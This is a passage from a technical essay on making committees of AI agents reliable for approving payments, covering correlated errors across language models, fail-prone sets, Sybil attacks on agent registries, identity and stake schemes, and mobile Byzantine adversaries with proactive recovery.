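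*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In 429 of the million cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

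Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different agent system didn't prevent the mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases.

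Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all the failures in the experiment.

Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the groups failed at least once, and the worst failed on 419 cases. One would expect these figures if 18 of the 48 programs had the circle mistake, because three programs picked at random would include at least two of those 18 about 31% of the time.

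Diversity was also no substitute for good programs. OpenAI's Codex wrote 11 of the 48 programs, and none of those 11 failed on any of the million cases. A group of three Codex programs would therefore have done better than many mixed groups. The experiment used only one specification and one program per configuration, so Codex might not do as well on another task.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

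*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, across more than 350 models, how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for two public leaderboards. The chance figures assume that each wrong answer is equally likely.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
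|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. A designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

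How much shared models matter depends on the question. If seven agents misread the amount on a badly scanned invoice, independent errors would probably produce several different amounts, and none would get the seven votes needed to certify it. If the agents' models tend to produce the same wrong amount, that amount could be certified. When the only choices are "approve" and "refuse", any two agents that are wrong about the same invoice give the same answer, so the risk depends on whether they are wrong about the same invoices.

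Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, every agent on the committee could similarly refuse a genuine supplier's invoices because they look unusual.

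### What ten copies are worth

Statisticians summarise the effect of correlation with an effective number of agents. Suppose n agents have errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ (rho), where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one agent's error. With independent agents it would be 1/n times that variance, so the group's average is as reliable as that of this many independent agents:

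effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten agents count as ten independent agents if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.7 even a million agents count as about 1.43 independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ in a simulated betting market. The agents ran mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and bet on which of two answers to a question was true.

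| Pairs of agents compared | ρ | Effective number for ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| Same model, with different roles such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Different model families | 0.40 | 2.19 |

The market of ten same-model agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the group grew from five agents to 40. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so models that learned from the same texts may share more errors on it than they would on invoices.

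Part of the correlation came from training models to give answers people prefer. In one family of models with 70 billion parameters, this training raised ρ from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a designer who avoided such models to make errors more independent would get more errors from each agent.

Models from different companies can also make highly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from earlier research.

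However, his measure makes correlation look high. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who say 50% for every event always have identical errors, so their correlation is 1, even if neither copied the other and nobody could have known the outcomes. A fairer comparison would measure humans and models on the same questions.

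An effective number also can't replace n in the rule n ≥ 3f + 1. It describes how much an average varies, whereas the designer needs the chance that more than f agents fail at once. Consider two committees of ten in which each agent is faulty 5% of the time:

- The first consists of five pairs. The two agents in a pair always fail together, and the pairs fail independently of one another.
- In the second, a common cause makes all ten agents faulty 0.58% of the time. Otherwise each agent fails independently about 4.4% of the time.

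Both committees have an average correlation of 1/9, so both have an effective number of five. But the chance of four or more faulty agents is 2.3% in the first and 0.65% in the second, so a designer can't work out this chance from the effective number alone.

### How much agreement should we expect?

The amount of excess agreement a researcher finds depends on how much agreement they expect from unrelated models. Kim and colleagues assumed that a mistaken model picks among the wrong answers at random, but some wrong answers are tempting to almost any reader. Some questions are also harder than others, so even unrelated models will often fail on the same ones.

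Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation then shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.

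The baseline also depends on which models the researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors appeared uncorrelated because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. After they added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of joint errors look independent.

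*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the errors of 38 models on ten benchmarks, allowing for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how often two mistaken models would give the same answer to each question. Pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement, the average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing was least alike. But the baseline used each model's overall error rate, so it didn't fully account for some questions being harder than others, which may explain part of the excess.

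To choose f or e, the designer needs to know how often the agents fail together on the committee's own work, whatever the reason, so the baseline doesn't matter. In the example with crude and skilful forgeries, there would be no excess correlation over a baseline that included difficulty, yet four or more agents accept a forgery about fifty times as often as they would if they failed independently.

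The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. If the agents share a weakness because they run on the same model, a different model may help. If a forged delivery note would fool any model, the committee needs other evidence, such as a call to the warehouse.

### Fail-prone sets

A designer who knows which agents might fail together can replace the number f with a list of fail-prone sets. In *Byzantine quorum systems* (1998), Malkhi and Reiter assume that in every run, some set on the list contains all the faulty nodes. They suggest grouping servers that are close together, share an administrator, or run identical hardware and software. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), Hirt and Maurer independently developed the same idea.

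The usual limit is the special case in which the list contains every set of f nodes. The one-third bound generalizes to the rule that agreement is possible only if no three fail-prone sets together cover all the nodes. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) calls this the Q³ condition and notes that it is equivalent to n > 3f in the special case. Like the one-third bound, it applies in a synchronous network without signatures, and under partial synchrony even with signatures.

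The condition is necessary for the same reason as the one-third bound. If three fail-prone sets covered all the agents, three computers could each run one set and reach an agreement that the ring proof rules out. An agent that belongs to several sets would run on only one of the computers.

The condition is also enough to build working quorums. For each fail-prone set, all the agents outside it form a quorum. If the faulty agents all belong to that set, the quorum can decide without them. A quorum that leaves out set A and one that leaves out set B share every agent that is in neither set. If all the shared agents could be faulty at once, they would fit into some fail-prone set C, and A, B and C would cover the whole committee. No three fail-prone sets do, so at least one of the shared agents is correct.

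Other tasks require stricter conditions. In one system that Malkhi and Reiter study, servers store unsigned data, and a reader has to tell the latest value from one that faulty servers made up. This requires that no *four* fail-prone sets together cover all the servers, which in the usual case means n > 4f.

### Twelve agents in three, four and five families

Suppose a committee has twelve agents, four from each of three model families, and any one family might fail as a whole. The families are then fail-prone sets, and the three of them cover all twelve agents, so agreement is impossible. Adding agents from the same families wouldn't help, because the three sets would still cover everyone even with 400 agents in each.

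Twelve agents split evenly across four model families can still reach agreement if any one family fails, because the nine agents in the other three families form a quorum.

This layout cannot tolerate an additional fault in an agent outside the failed family, such as one whose key somebody has stolen. If the families are A, B, C and D, one fail-prone set then consists of family A and the first agent of D, another of family B and the second agent of D, and a third of family C and the third agent of D. These three sets together cover all twelve agents, so agreement is impossible again.

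| Agents | Layout | What may fail at once | Most agents that three sets can cover | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 families of 4 | One family | 12 | No |
| 12 | 4 families of 3 | One family | 9 | Yes |
| 12 | 4 families of 3 | One family and one other agent | 12 | No |
| 16 | 4 families of 4 | One family and one other agent | 15 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 families of 2 | One family and one other agent | 9 | Yes |

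Adding a fifth family therefore helps more than adding agents from the first four. For example, ten agents in five families can tolerate some faults that twelve agents in four families can't.

Signed votes and a known limit on message delay make the condition for agreement easier to meet. The argument for this setting divides the agents into two groups, so agreement requires only that no two fail-prone sets together include every agent. Twelve agents in three families of four meet this condition even if one agent outside the failing family is also faulty, because each fail-prone set then has five agents and two sets contain at most ten.

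When all the families are the same size, counting agents gives the same answers as the list, but the list can help when their sizes differ. Suppose ten agents form one family of four and three families of two. Setting f = 4 to allow for the large family would require thirteen agents. With the list, ten are enough, because any three families leave out at least two agents. The designer can also add every pair of agents to the list without breaking the condition. The nodes then have to check who voted as well as how many, because six votes from the three small families form a quorum but six from the large family and one small family don't.

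### What belongs in one set

Model families are only one way to group the agents. If all twelve agents use the same supplier database and a false entry in it would make them all faulty, the list has to include a set with all twelve. That set alone covers the committee, so no protocol can guarantee agreement. Similarly, if three cloud companies each run four of the agents and any one of the companies might tamper with the agents it runs, agreement can't be guaranteed even if the agents use twelve different models.

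Twelve agents can tolerate the failure of any one model family or any one cloud company if the designer spreads them evenly across four families and four companies. Each fail-prone set then has three members, so any three sets cover at most nine of the twelve agents.

Models with different brand names may belong to the same family. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share, including their training data, base model and tools, and notes that changing vendors usually leaves the training data shared. Developers also often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models distilled from one teacher had more weaknesses in common than the models they started from. If two of the four families come from the same teacher,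 the designer may have to count them as one, which leaves three and makes agreement impossible.

A designer who lists fail-prone sets still has to estimate how likely faults are to fall outside the list. Suppose each agent is faulty on its own in 5% of runs, and each model family also fails as a whole in 1% of runs, independently of the others. A committee of twelve can tolerate any three faulty agents.

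| Model families | Agents in each | Chance of more than three faulty agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.4% |

With these numbers, moving from one family to three makes the committee more likely to exceed its limit, because any of the three can fail and each has enough agents to exceed the limit by itself. With four families, the committee can tolerate the failure of one, but there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine agents is faulty at the same time, which would exceed the limit. Adding families lowers the risk only when there are enough of them for each to be small.

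The number of families affects what can go wrong once the limit is exceeded, as well as the chance of exceeding it. If the committee has one family and it fails, all twelve agents may approve the same forged invoice. If it has three and one fails, the four faulty agents might get different nodes to record different decisions, but they don't have enough votes to approve an invoice by themselves. A company that fears a large fraudulent payment more than an inconsistent ledger could reasonably prefer three families to one.

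Checks in ordinary code can add more independence than another model does. A human reviewer can also help, but Ghanem warns that people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The company should therefore have its reviewers examine the invoice before they see the agents' votes.

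## Known membership and agents that can be copied

A threshold of one third means little unless the agents agree on whom to count. The committee's programs have ten names on their list (n = 10), so they set the quorum at seven and stop waiting once seven of those names have voted. If five more names appear and the programs still accept seven votes, two quorums may have no member in common, so one could approve a payment that the other refuses. A larger quorum fixes this unless all five new names belong to one attacker.

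### What a third of the votes costs

In a Sybil attack, one party on a network poses as many. John Douceur described the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names they present to others. Systems that rely on many participants assume that different identities belong to different entities, and a Sybil attack violates that assumption.

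Suppose a network has 100 honest agents with one identity each. An attacker who adds 50 identities holds exactly a third of the 150 total, which is one more identity than the network can tolerate. At a made-up price of ten cents per identity, the attack costs five dollars. Recruiting more honest agents hardly helps, because the attacker needs only one more identity for every two honest agents added. With 10,000 honest agents, the attack would cost $500.

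If no trusted authority vouches for the identities, agents can prove they are distinct only by doing something one entity could not do alone. Douceur considers solving puzzles that take computing power, storing large amounts of random data, and replying quickly to requests. An attacker with forty times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as forty members. The tests also have to take place at the same time, or the attacker can solve a puzzle as agent 11 and then reuse the same computer as agent 12. If existing members vouch for newcomers instead, and three vouchers are enough, three faulty members can admit any number of invented agents. An interview would be no better for AI agents, since one model can answer under forty names.

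Douceur estimates that if each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. If φ is one third and g is four, that fraction is one twelfth. The estimate is slightly low because the extra identities also increase the total number of identities. If every honest entity has one identity and φ is one third, the exact limit is 1/(2g + 1), which is one ninth when g is four.

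### Why unlimited names defeat every threshold

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove in *Permissionless Consensus* that if each faulty party can use any number of names, no protocol can guarantee agreement, however small the share of faulty parties. This holds even if every party signs its messages and they arrive on time.

The proof compares three runs, each with ten parties, at most two of them faulty. A committee with a fixed membership list could tolerate that many faults. In every run, the parties send the same messages under the same eighteen names, using nine names to support approval and nine to support refusal.

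- *Run 1.* Agents 1 to 9 are correct and want to refuse. Agent 10 is faulty and invents nine agents that want to approve. By validity, agents 1 to 9 refuse.
- *Run 2.* Agent 1 still wants to refuse. Agents 2 to 9 are correct, want to approve, and go by names that agent 10 invented in run 1. Agent 10 now invents eight agents that want to refuse and one that wants to approve. Agent 1 receives the same messages as before, so it refuses. By agreement, agents 2 to 9 refuse too.
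- *Run 3.* Agent 1 is now faulty as well and only pretends to want to refuse. All the correct agents want to approve, so by validity they must approve. But they receive the same messages as in run 2, where they refused.

Agent 10 doesn't need to forge signatures, because it holds the keys of all the agents it invents. Two faulty parties can also be an arbitrarily small share of a large enough group. Since signatures don't stop an attacker from inventing agents, the protocol has to limit something that the attacker can't create at will.

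### Forty copies under one operator

Instead of names, a protocol could count keys, operators, owners or models. Suppose 100 agents vote. A hosting company runs 40 of them for five customers, all on one model and sharing ten keys. Each of the other 60 has its own key, operator and owner, and together they use five other models. The table shows the share of the votes that a dishonest hosting company would have under each count.

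| What gets one vote | Total votes | Votes the company controls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each running instance | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Each key | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| Each model | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Each operator | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Each owner | 65 | 5 | 7.7% |

The company controls more than a third of the votes only if each instance has a vote. The designer's calculation and the program must both count operators or both count instances. A designer who assumes that one operator in 61 is dishonest gets no protection if the program accepts a vote from every instance.

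The right unit to count depends on the fault. It is the operator if a hosting company is dishonest and the owner if a customer is. Counting operators wouldn't protect the network from a flaw in a model that many of them use, so the designer has to consider shared failures separately.

Some units are also much easier to multiply than others. The company can start another instance or generate another key in moments. Training a new model is expensive, but slightly altering an existing one is not, and the altered copy has different weights. Setting up a second company takes money and paperwork, though perhaps not enough to deter someone trying to steal a large payment. The protocol can check a key directly, but detecting that ten keys belong to one company requires outside evidence.

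### Agreement when the list is unknown

Blockchains deal with Sybil identities by tying voting power to a scarce resource. The resource is computing power in Bitcoin and, in many newer systems, *stake*, which is money a participant has locked up as a deposit. A participant who splits either among fifty identities gains no extra influence.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden classify protocols by how much information about the participants is available to each protocol. The table gives the largest faulty share that still allows agreement when messages are signed, measured as a share of the resource in the first three rows and of the nodes in the last.

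| Setting | What the protocol knows | Example | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing about who is taking part | Bitcoin | Under 1/2, with high probability | Impossible |
| Dynamically available | A changing list, some of whose members may be absent | Ouroboros | Under 1/2, with high probability | Impossible |
| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list whose correct members all take part | Algorand | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |
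| Permissioned | A fixed list whose correct members all take part | Tendermint | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |

In the fully permissionless setting, every deterministic protocol has a run that never ends, even if the network delivers messages on time. A faulty party with a tiny share of the resource can cause this just by delaying its own messages. Randomness makes such runs unlikely but can't rule them out.

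Agreement under partial synchrony is impossible in the first two settings, even if no agent is faulty. Suppose a network lists 100 agents, and agents 1 to 50 hear nothing from the other 50. The first 50 must decide on their own, because the others may have switched off. But the others may only be cut off, as in a provider's outage, and could reach the opposite decision. A fixed quorum of 67 would prevent the split, but the network would stop whenever 34 agents switched off.

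The quasi-permissionless setting avoids this problem by assuming that every correct agent on the list stays active. Operators who start and stop agents to save money would break that assumption unless each agent left the list before it shut down.

Nodes can also reach agreement without being given n or f if each node has exactly one identity. *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (Khanchandani and Wattenhofer, 2021) shows that n > 3f is still enough in a synchronous network. Each node counts the nodes it has received messages from and uses one third and two thirds of that count as its thresholds.

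Suppose seven agents are correct and three are faulty. All seven correct agents announce themselves in the first round. One faulty agent announces itself to everyone, and the other two contact only agent 5. Agent 4 has heard from eight agents and needs six matching messages to accept a claim, while agent 5 has heard from ten and needs seven. The seven correct agents can send enough messages for both to accept. The faulty agents can't reach even the lower threshold alone, because each one that announces itself also raises the count used to set the threshold. Agent 4 would need three messages but has heard from only one faulty agent, and agent 5 would need four but has heard from only three.

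This method fails if one party can announce itself under many names. It also needs a known limit on message delay. Without one, an agent can't tell whether it has heard from everybody, and Khanchandani and Wattenhofer prove that agreement is then impossible, even if agents can make random choices.

### Changing a known group

A group that starts with an agreed membership list can later change it by agreement, which is called reconfiguration. The committee can treat "admit agent 11" as a command in its sequence, say number 500. Commands up to 500 need seven votes out of ten, and later ones need eight out of eleven. The change must take effect at a set position in the sequence. Otherwise, agents that heard of it at different times would use different quorums.

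Reconfiguration keeps the count consistent, but it doesn't establish who controls a new member. An attacker could submit five applicants that behave well and join one at a time. Once all five have joined, the attacker holds five of fifteen votes, but the committee can tolerate only four faulty members.

Former members are also a risk, because they still have their old keys. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that stake-based protocols that rely on ordinary signatures are vulnerable to a *long-range attack*, in which someone who collects enough old keys signs an alternative history that starts when those keys still counted. Keys that expire can prevent this. A company that retires an agent should therefore make sure the agent's key can't sign anything new, since deleting the agent doesn't delete copies of the key.

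### Registries full of placeholders

Several public blockchains now have registries where anyone can list an agent for a transaction fee. Many follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based agent markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October.

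Most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues examined were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, about 12,000 agents in total, had a valid registration file and declared a service. If a protocol counted every registration in n, a two-thirds quorum would need about 116,000 votes and might never form. Counting only the agents that respond would let an attacker gain votes by registering in bulk. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents.

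Ownership records don't show how many independent parties there are. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership was spread much more evenly, yet 85% of the agents with usable descriptions had one of two standard texts. Those agents could belong to thousands of customers of the same product or to one person with thousands of wallets.

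ERC-8004 also lets clients publish feedback, but this may do little to separate real agents from invented ones. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new wallet. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as likely Sybils, depending on the blockchain. According to Zhang and colleagues, this analysis looked for reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. A shared source is good reason for suspicion but not proof, because a platform may also fund its customers' wallets.

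The same problem arises outside blockchains. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites security researchers who looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but the researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. A vote among Moltbook's agents would therefore be a poor measure of how many people agreed, even though running 88 agents isn't dishonest in itself.

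### Tying agents to people and companies

Douceur's solution was a trusted authority that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of 90 papers on the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution.

Designers have adapted certification to agents by linking each one to a person or company. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that every agent identity should belong to a user with a verified legal identity. A cryptographic proof can confirm the verification without publishing the user's details. The identity check makes new user identities harder to obtain, but it doesn't limit how many agents a verified company can register. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. To stop such a swarm, the protocol has to assign votes to verified companies, regardless of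 how many agents each one runs.

Reid and colleagues recommend showing which agents have the same person or organisation behind them, and giving each person at most one root credential. They acknowledge that checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards are hard to scale. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them for agents. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw, and current decentralised systems rely on ones that expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

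Standards written for agents are less mature. In a May 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status, although developers sometimes use drafts in real systems.

Even a verified owner may replace the software behind an identity. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't account for code changes. A member that joined as a tested agent could therefore keep its vote after its owner installed a different model. The paper calls for a way to bind together the responsible user, the agent's code and a means of holding someone accountable.

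### Deposits and limits on trust

Systems that require deposits don't need to identify anyone. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that a stake-based protocol can work under partial synchrony if faulty participants always control less than a third of the total stake and all correct stakeholders stay active. An attacker gains nothing by dividing a deposit among fifty agents, and some systems confiscate the deposits of participants that break the rules.

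When deposits determine voting power, the designer has to argue that no attacker can afford a third of the total stake. If honest participants have deposited $100,000, an attacker needs $50,000, which may be worth risking to get a million-dollar payment approved. Deposits also give the most votes to the richest operators, who may not be the best at checking invoices.

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve limits losses instead of counting votes. Each agent limits how much money it trusts certain others with, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these limits. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to agents in an attacker's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there, however many identities the attacker creates inside the group. Each payment reserves part of the limit, and that part is released after a good review or permanently used up after a bad one.

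AgentValve can limit what a buyer loses to a dishonest seller. In tests with up to 10,000 artificial Sybil identities, losses stayed within this limit, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. But AgentValve starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and it relies on an existing blockchain to put payments in order. That blockchain still has to solve the agreement problem and resist Sybil identities.

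### Which populations have a reliable list

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments. Known membership is a realistic assumption for the first group. A company that runs its own payments committee chooses the ten keys, and a copied agent without a listed key has no vote. But the company has to keep control of the list. If the program that starts extra agents at busy times can also add their keys, an attacker who hijacks that program can create as many voters as they need.

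A group of companies can have a reliable membership list too, if their contract gives each company a fixed number of votes. With ten companies and one vote each, f = 3 means three dishonest companies, however many agents each one runs. The companies need to check whether any two members have the same owner, and check again after every merger.

The assumption of known membership fails in an open network because anyone can add agents and nobody has the authority to decide which of them belong together. The network can count stake or computing power instead, but the one-third limit then applies to that resource and not to the share of agents that are dishonest. The network can get a usable membership list by admitting only agents approved by a body that everyone trusts, but then it is no longer open.

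## Faults that move or spread

A company may know which ten agents are on its committee but not how long it can trust each one. Suppose an attacker hijacks agents 1 to 3 on Monday, 4 to 6 on Tuesday and 7 to 9 on Wednesday, and loses control of each group when the company restarts it overnight. No more than three agents are ever faulty at once, but by Wednesday evening only agent 10 has followed the protocol throughout. The definition used so far counts an agent as faulty if it deviates at any point, so nine of the ten are faulty and the theorems' guarantees don't apply.

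### Static, adaptive and mobile adversaries

A *static* adversary chooses which nodes to take over before the run starts, while an *adaptive* adversary chooses them during the run, after seeing some of the messages. Either can take over at most f nodes in total and keeps control of them until the run ends.

If the protocol is deterministic and the membership list is fixed, an adaptive adversary is no more dangerous than a static one. A faulty node may follow the protocol for any length of time before deviating, so a proof that covers every choice of f faulty nodes also covers nodes that the adversary corrupts partway through.

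Whether an attacker must choose its targets in advance matters when the designer selects voters at random. Suppose a company has 100 agents and draws ten at random to vote on each payment, and an attacker can take over ten of the 100. If the attacker must choose its ten before the draw, four or more of them end up on the committee in about 0.8% of draws. An adaptive attacker can wait for the draw and then take over four of the committee's members.

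A mobile adversary can also leave nodes and take over others. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced this model, in which the adversary may hold only a limited share of the nodes in any round but may eventually reach every node. When the adversary leaves a node, the node reboots by erasing its working memory, loading a fresh copy of its program from read-only storage, and getting new random numbers. The adversary has read the old numbers and could use them to predict the node's random choices.

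A reboot doesn't recover secrets that the attacker has already copied. Suppose the agents hold shares of a key, and any seven shares are enough to sign a payment order. An attacker that copies three shares a day has enough by the third day. Ostrovsky and Yung prevent this by having the nodes replace their shares without changing the secret.

In a smaller example, the secret is 20, and agents 1, 2 and 3 hold the values of the line 20 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 23, 26 and 29. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. To refresh the shares, the agents jointly generate a random line through zero, say 5x, and each adds its own value on that line. The new shares are 28, 36 and 44, and the secret is still 20. An attacker that combines agent 1's old share (23) with agent 2's new one (36) gets a line whose value at x = 0 is 10 instead of 20. The agents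 have to erase their old shares, and Ostrovsky and Yung note that protection against a mobile attacker is impossible if machines can't erase anything.

### Four models and their thresholds

The number of nodes a group needs depends on what a node does just after the attacker leaves it. Researchers call such a node *cured*, although its memory may still contain whatever the attacker put there. They have studied four models, named here after the people who proposed them. In each, the network is synchronous, f is the number of nodes the attacker holds at one time, and the attacker can't alter a node's stored code or identity.

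| Model | What a cured node does | Agreement requires | Nodes needed for f = 3 | f tolerated by ten nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | Nothing harmful: the attacker moves along with a message, so no node is in the cured state when nodes send | n > 3f | 10 | 3 |
| Garay | It knows the attacker has just left, and stays silent for one round | n > 4f | 13 | 2 |
| Bonnet | It doesn't know, and may send everyone the same wrong message | n > 5f | 16 | 1 |
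| Sasaki | It doesn't know, and sends messages the attacker prepared, which may differ from one receiver to the next | n > 6f | 19 | 1 |

In *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement*, Bonnet, Défago and colleagues (2014) proved that the bound for their own model was exact and reported that the bounds for Sasaki's and Buhrman's models were too. Garay's original algorithm needed n > 6f. Banu and colleagues later reduced this to n > 4f, but in 2014 it was still unknown whether fewer nodes would be enough. Pan and Potop-Butucaru have since given 4f + 1 as the minimum in *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*.

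A single formula explains the differences. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, studied a weaker problem, in which the nodes only have to end up with values close to one another. They started from an earlier result for a family of averaging algorithms, which need

n > 3a + 2s + b

where *a* nodes may tell different nodes different things, *s* nodes may lie but tell everyone the same lie, and *b* nodes have faults that everyone can see, such as silence. The weights match familiar cases. Liars who can't equivocate only have to be in the minority, while equivocation brings back the one-third bound.

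In every model, the f nodes that the attacker holds can equivocate, which accounts for 3f. In Garay's model, up to f cured nodes are silent, which adds f. In Bonnet's, they may all send the same false message to every node, which adds 2f. In Sasaki's, they can equivocate as freely as the nodes the attacker holds, which adds 3f. Bonomi and colleagues proved that these conditions are also necessary for approximate agreement.

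Bonnet and colleagues' proof that five nodes can't tolerate one mobile attacker compares three runs:

- *Run 1.* Agents 3, 4 and 5 want to refuse. The attacker alternates between agents 1 and 2, and leaves each with the memory it would have had if it had wanted to approve. In every round, one of them is faulty and the other is cured, and both send the messages of an agent that wants to approve. By validity, the others refuse.
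- *Run 2.* Agents 1, 2 and 5 want to approve, and the attacker alternates between agents 3 and 4 in the same way. By validity, the others approve.
- *Run 3.* The attacker stays on agent 5. Agents 1 and 2 want to approve, and agents 3 and 4 want to refuse. Agent 5 behaves towards agents 1 and 2 as it did in run 2, and towards agents 3 and 4 as it did in run 1.

In run 3, agents 3 and 4 receive the same messages as in run 1, so they refuse. Agents 1 and 2 receive the same messages as in run 2, so they approve, and the protocol violates agreement.

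Exact agreement against a mobile attacker also requires at least one node to stay free of the attacker's control for a number of rounds that grows with n. Pan and Potop-Butucaru's algorithms need 3n rounds, or 39 for a committee of thirteen. An attacker that holds three agents at a time could visit all thirteen in five rounds, and nothing in the protocol prevents this, so the designer has to assume it won't happen. Even after a decision, the nodes have to confirm it again in every round, because the attacker may have overwritten it on some of them.

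Keeping a value available for others to read is less demanding than reaching agreement. *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) shows that storage that several clients can read and write is impossible when n ≤ 3f in Garay's model and when n ≤ 4f in Bonnet's and Sasaki's models.

### Restarting nodes before anyone suspects them

These models don't explain why an attacker would ever leave a node. In practice, somebody has to remove the attacker. Castro and Liskov added a procedure for this, called *proactive recovery*, to PBFT in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), and described it in more detail in a 2002 article. The procedure restarts every node on a schedule, whether or not it seems faulty, because a hijacked node may behave correctly until the attacker controls enough others.

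1. *Clean code.* A timer that the attacker can't change hands control to a small program in read-only memory. This program saves the node's data, reboots the machine, and compares the operating system and the service software with a stored digest. If they don't match, it can fetch correct copies from the other nodes.
2. *Fresh keys.* The node announces new keys, and the others reject messages that use the old ones. Otherwise an attacker that had copied the old keys could go on impersonating the node.
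3. *State repair.* The node compares digests of its data with those of the other nodes, section by section, and replaces only what is out of date or corrupt.

A recovering node has to keep its data through the restart and continue participating. It may have been healthy before the restart, and if it lost its data, the recovery itself could push the number of faults over the limit.

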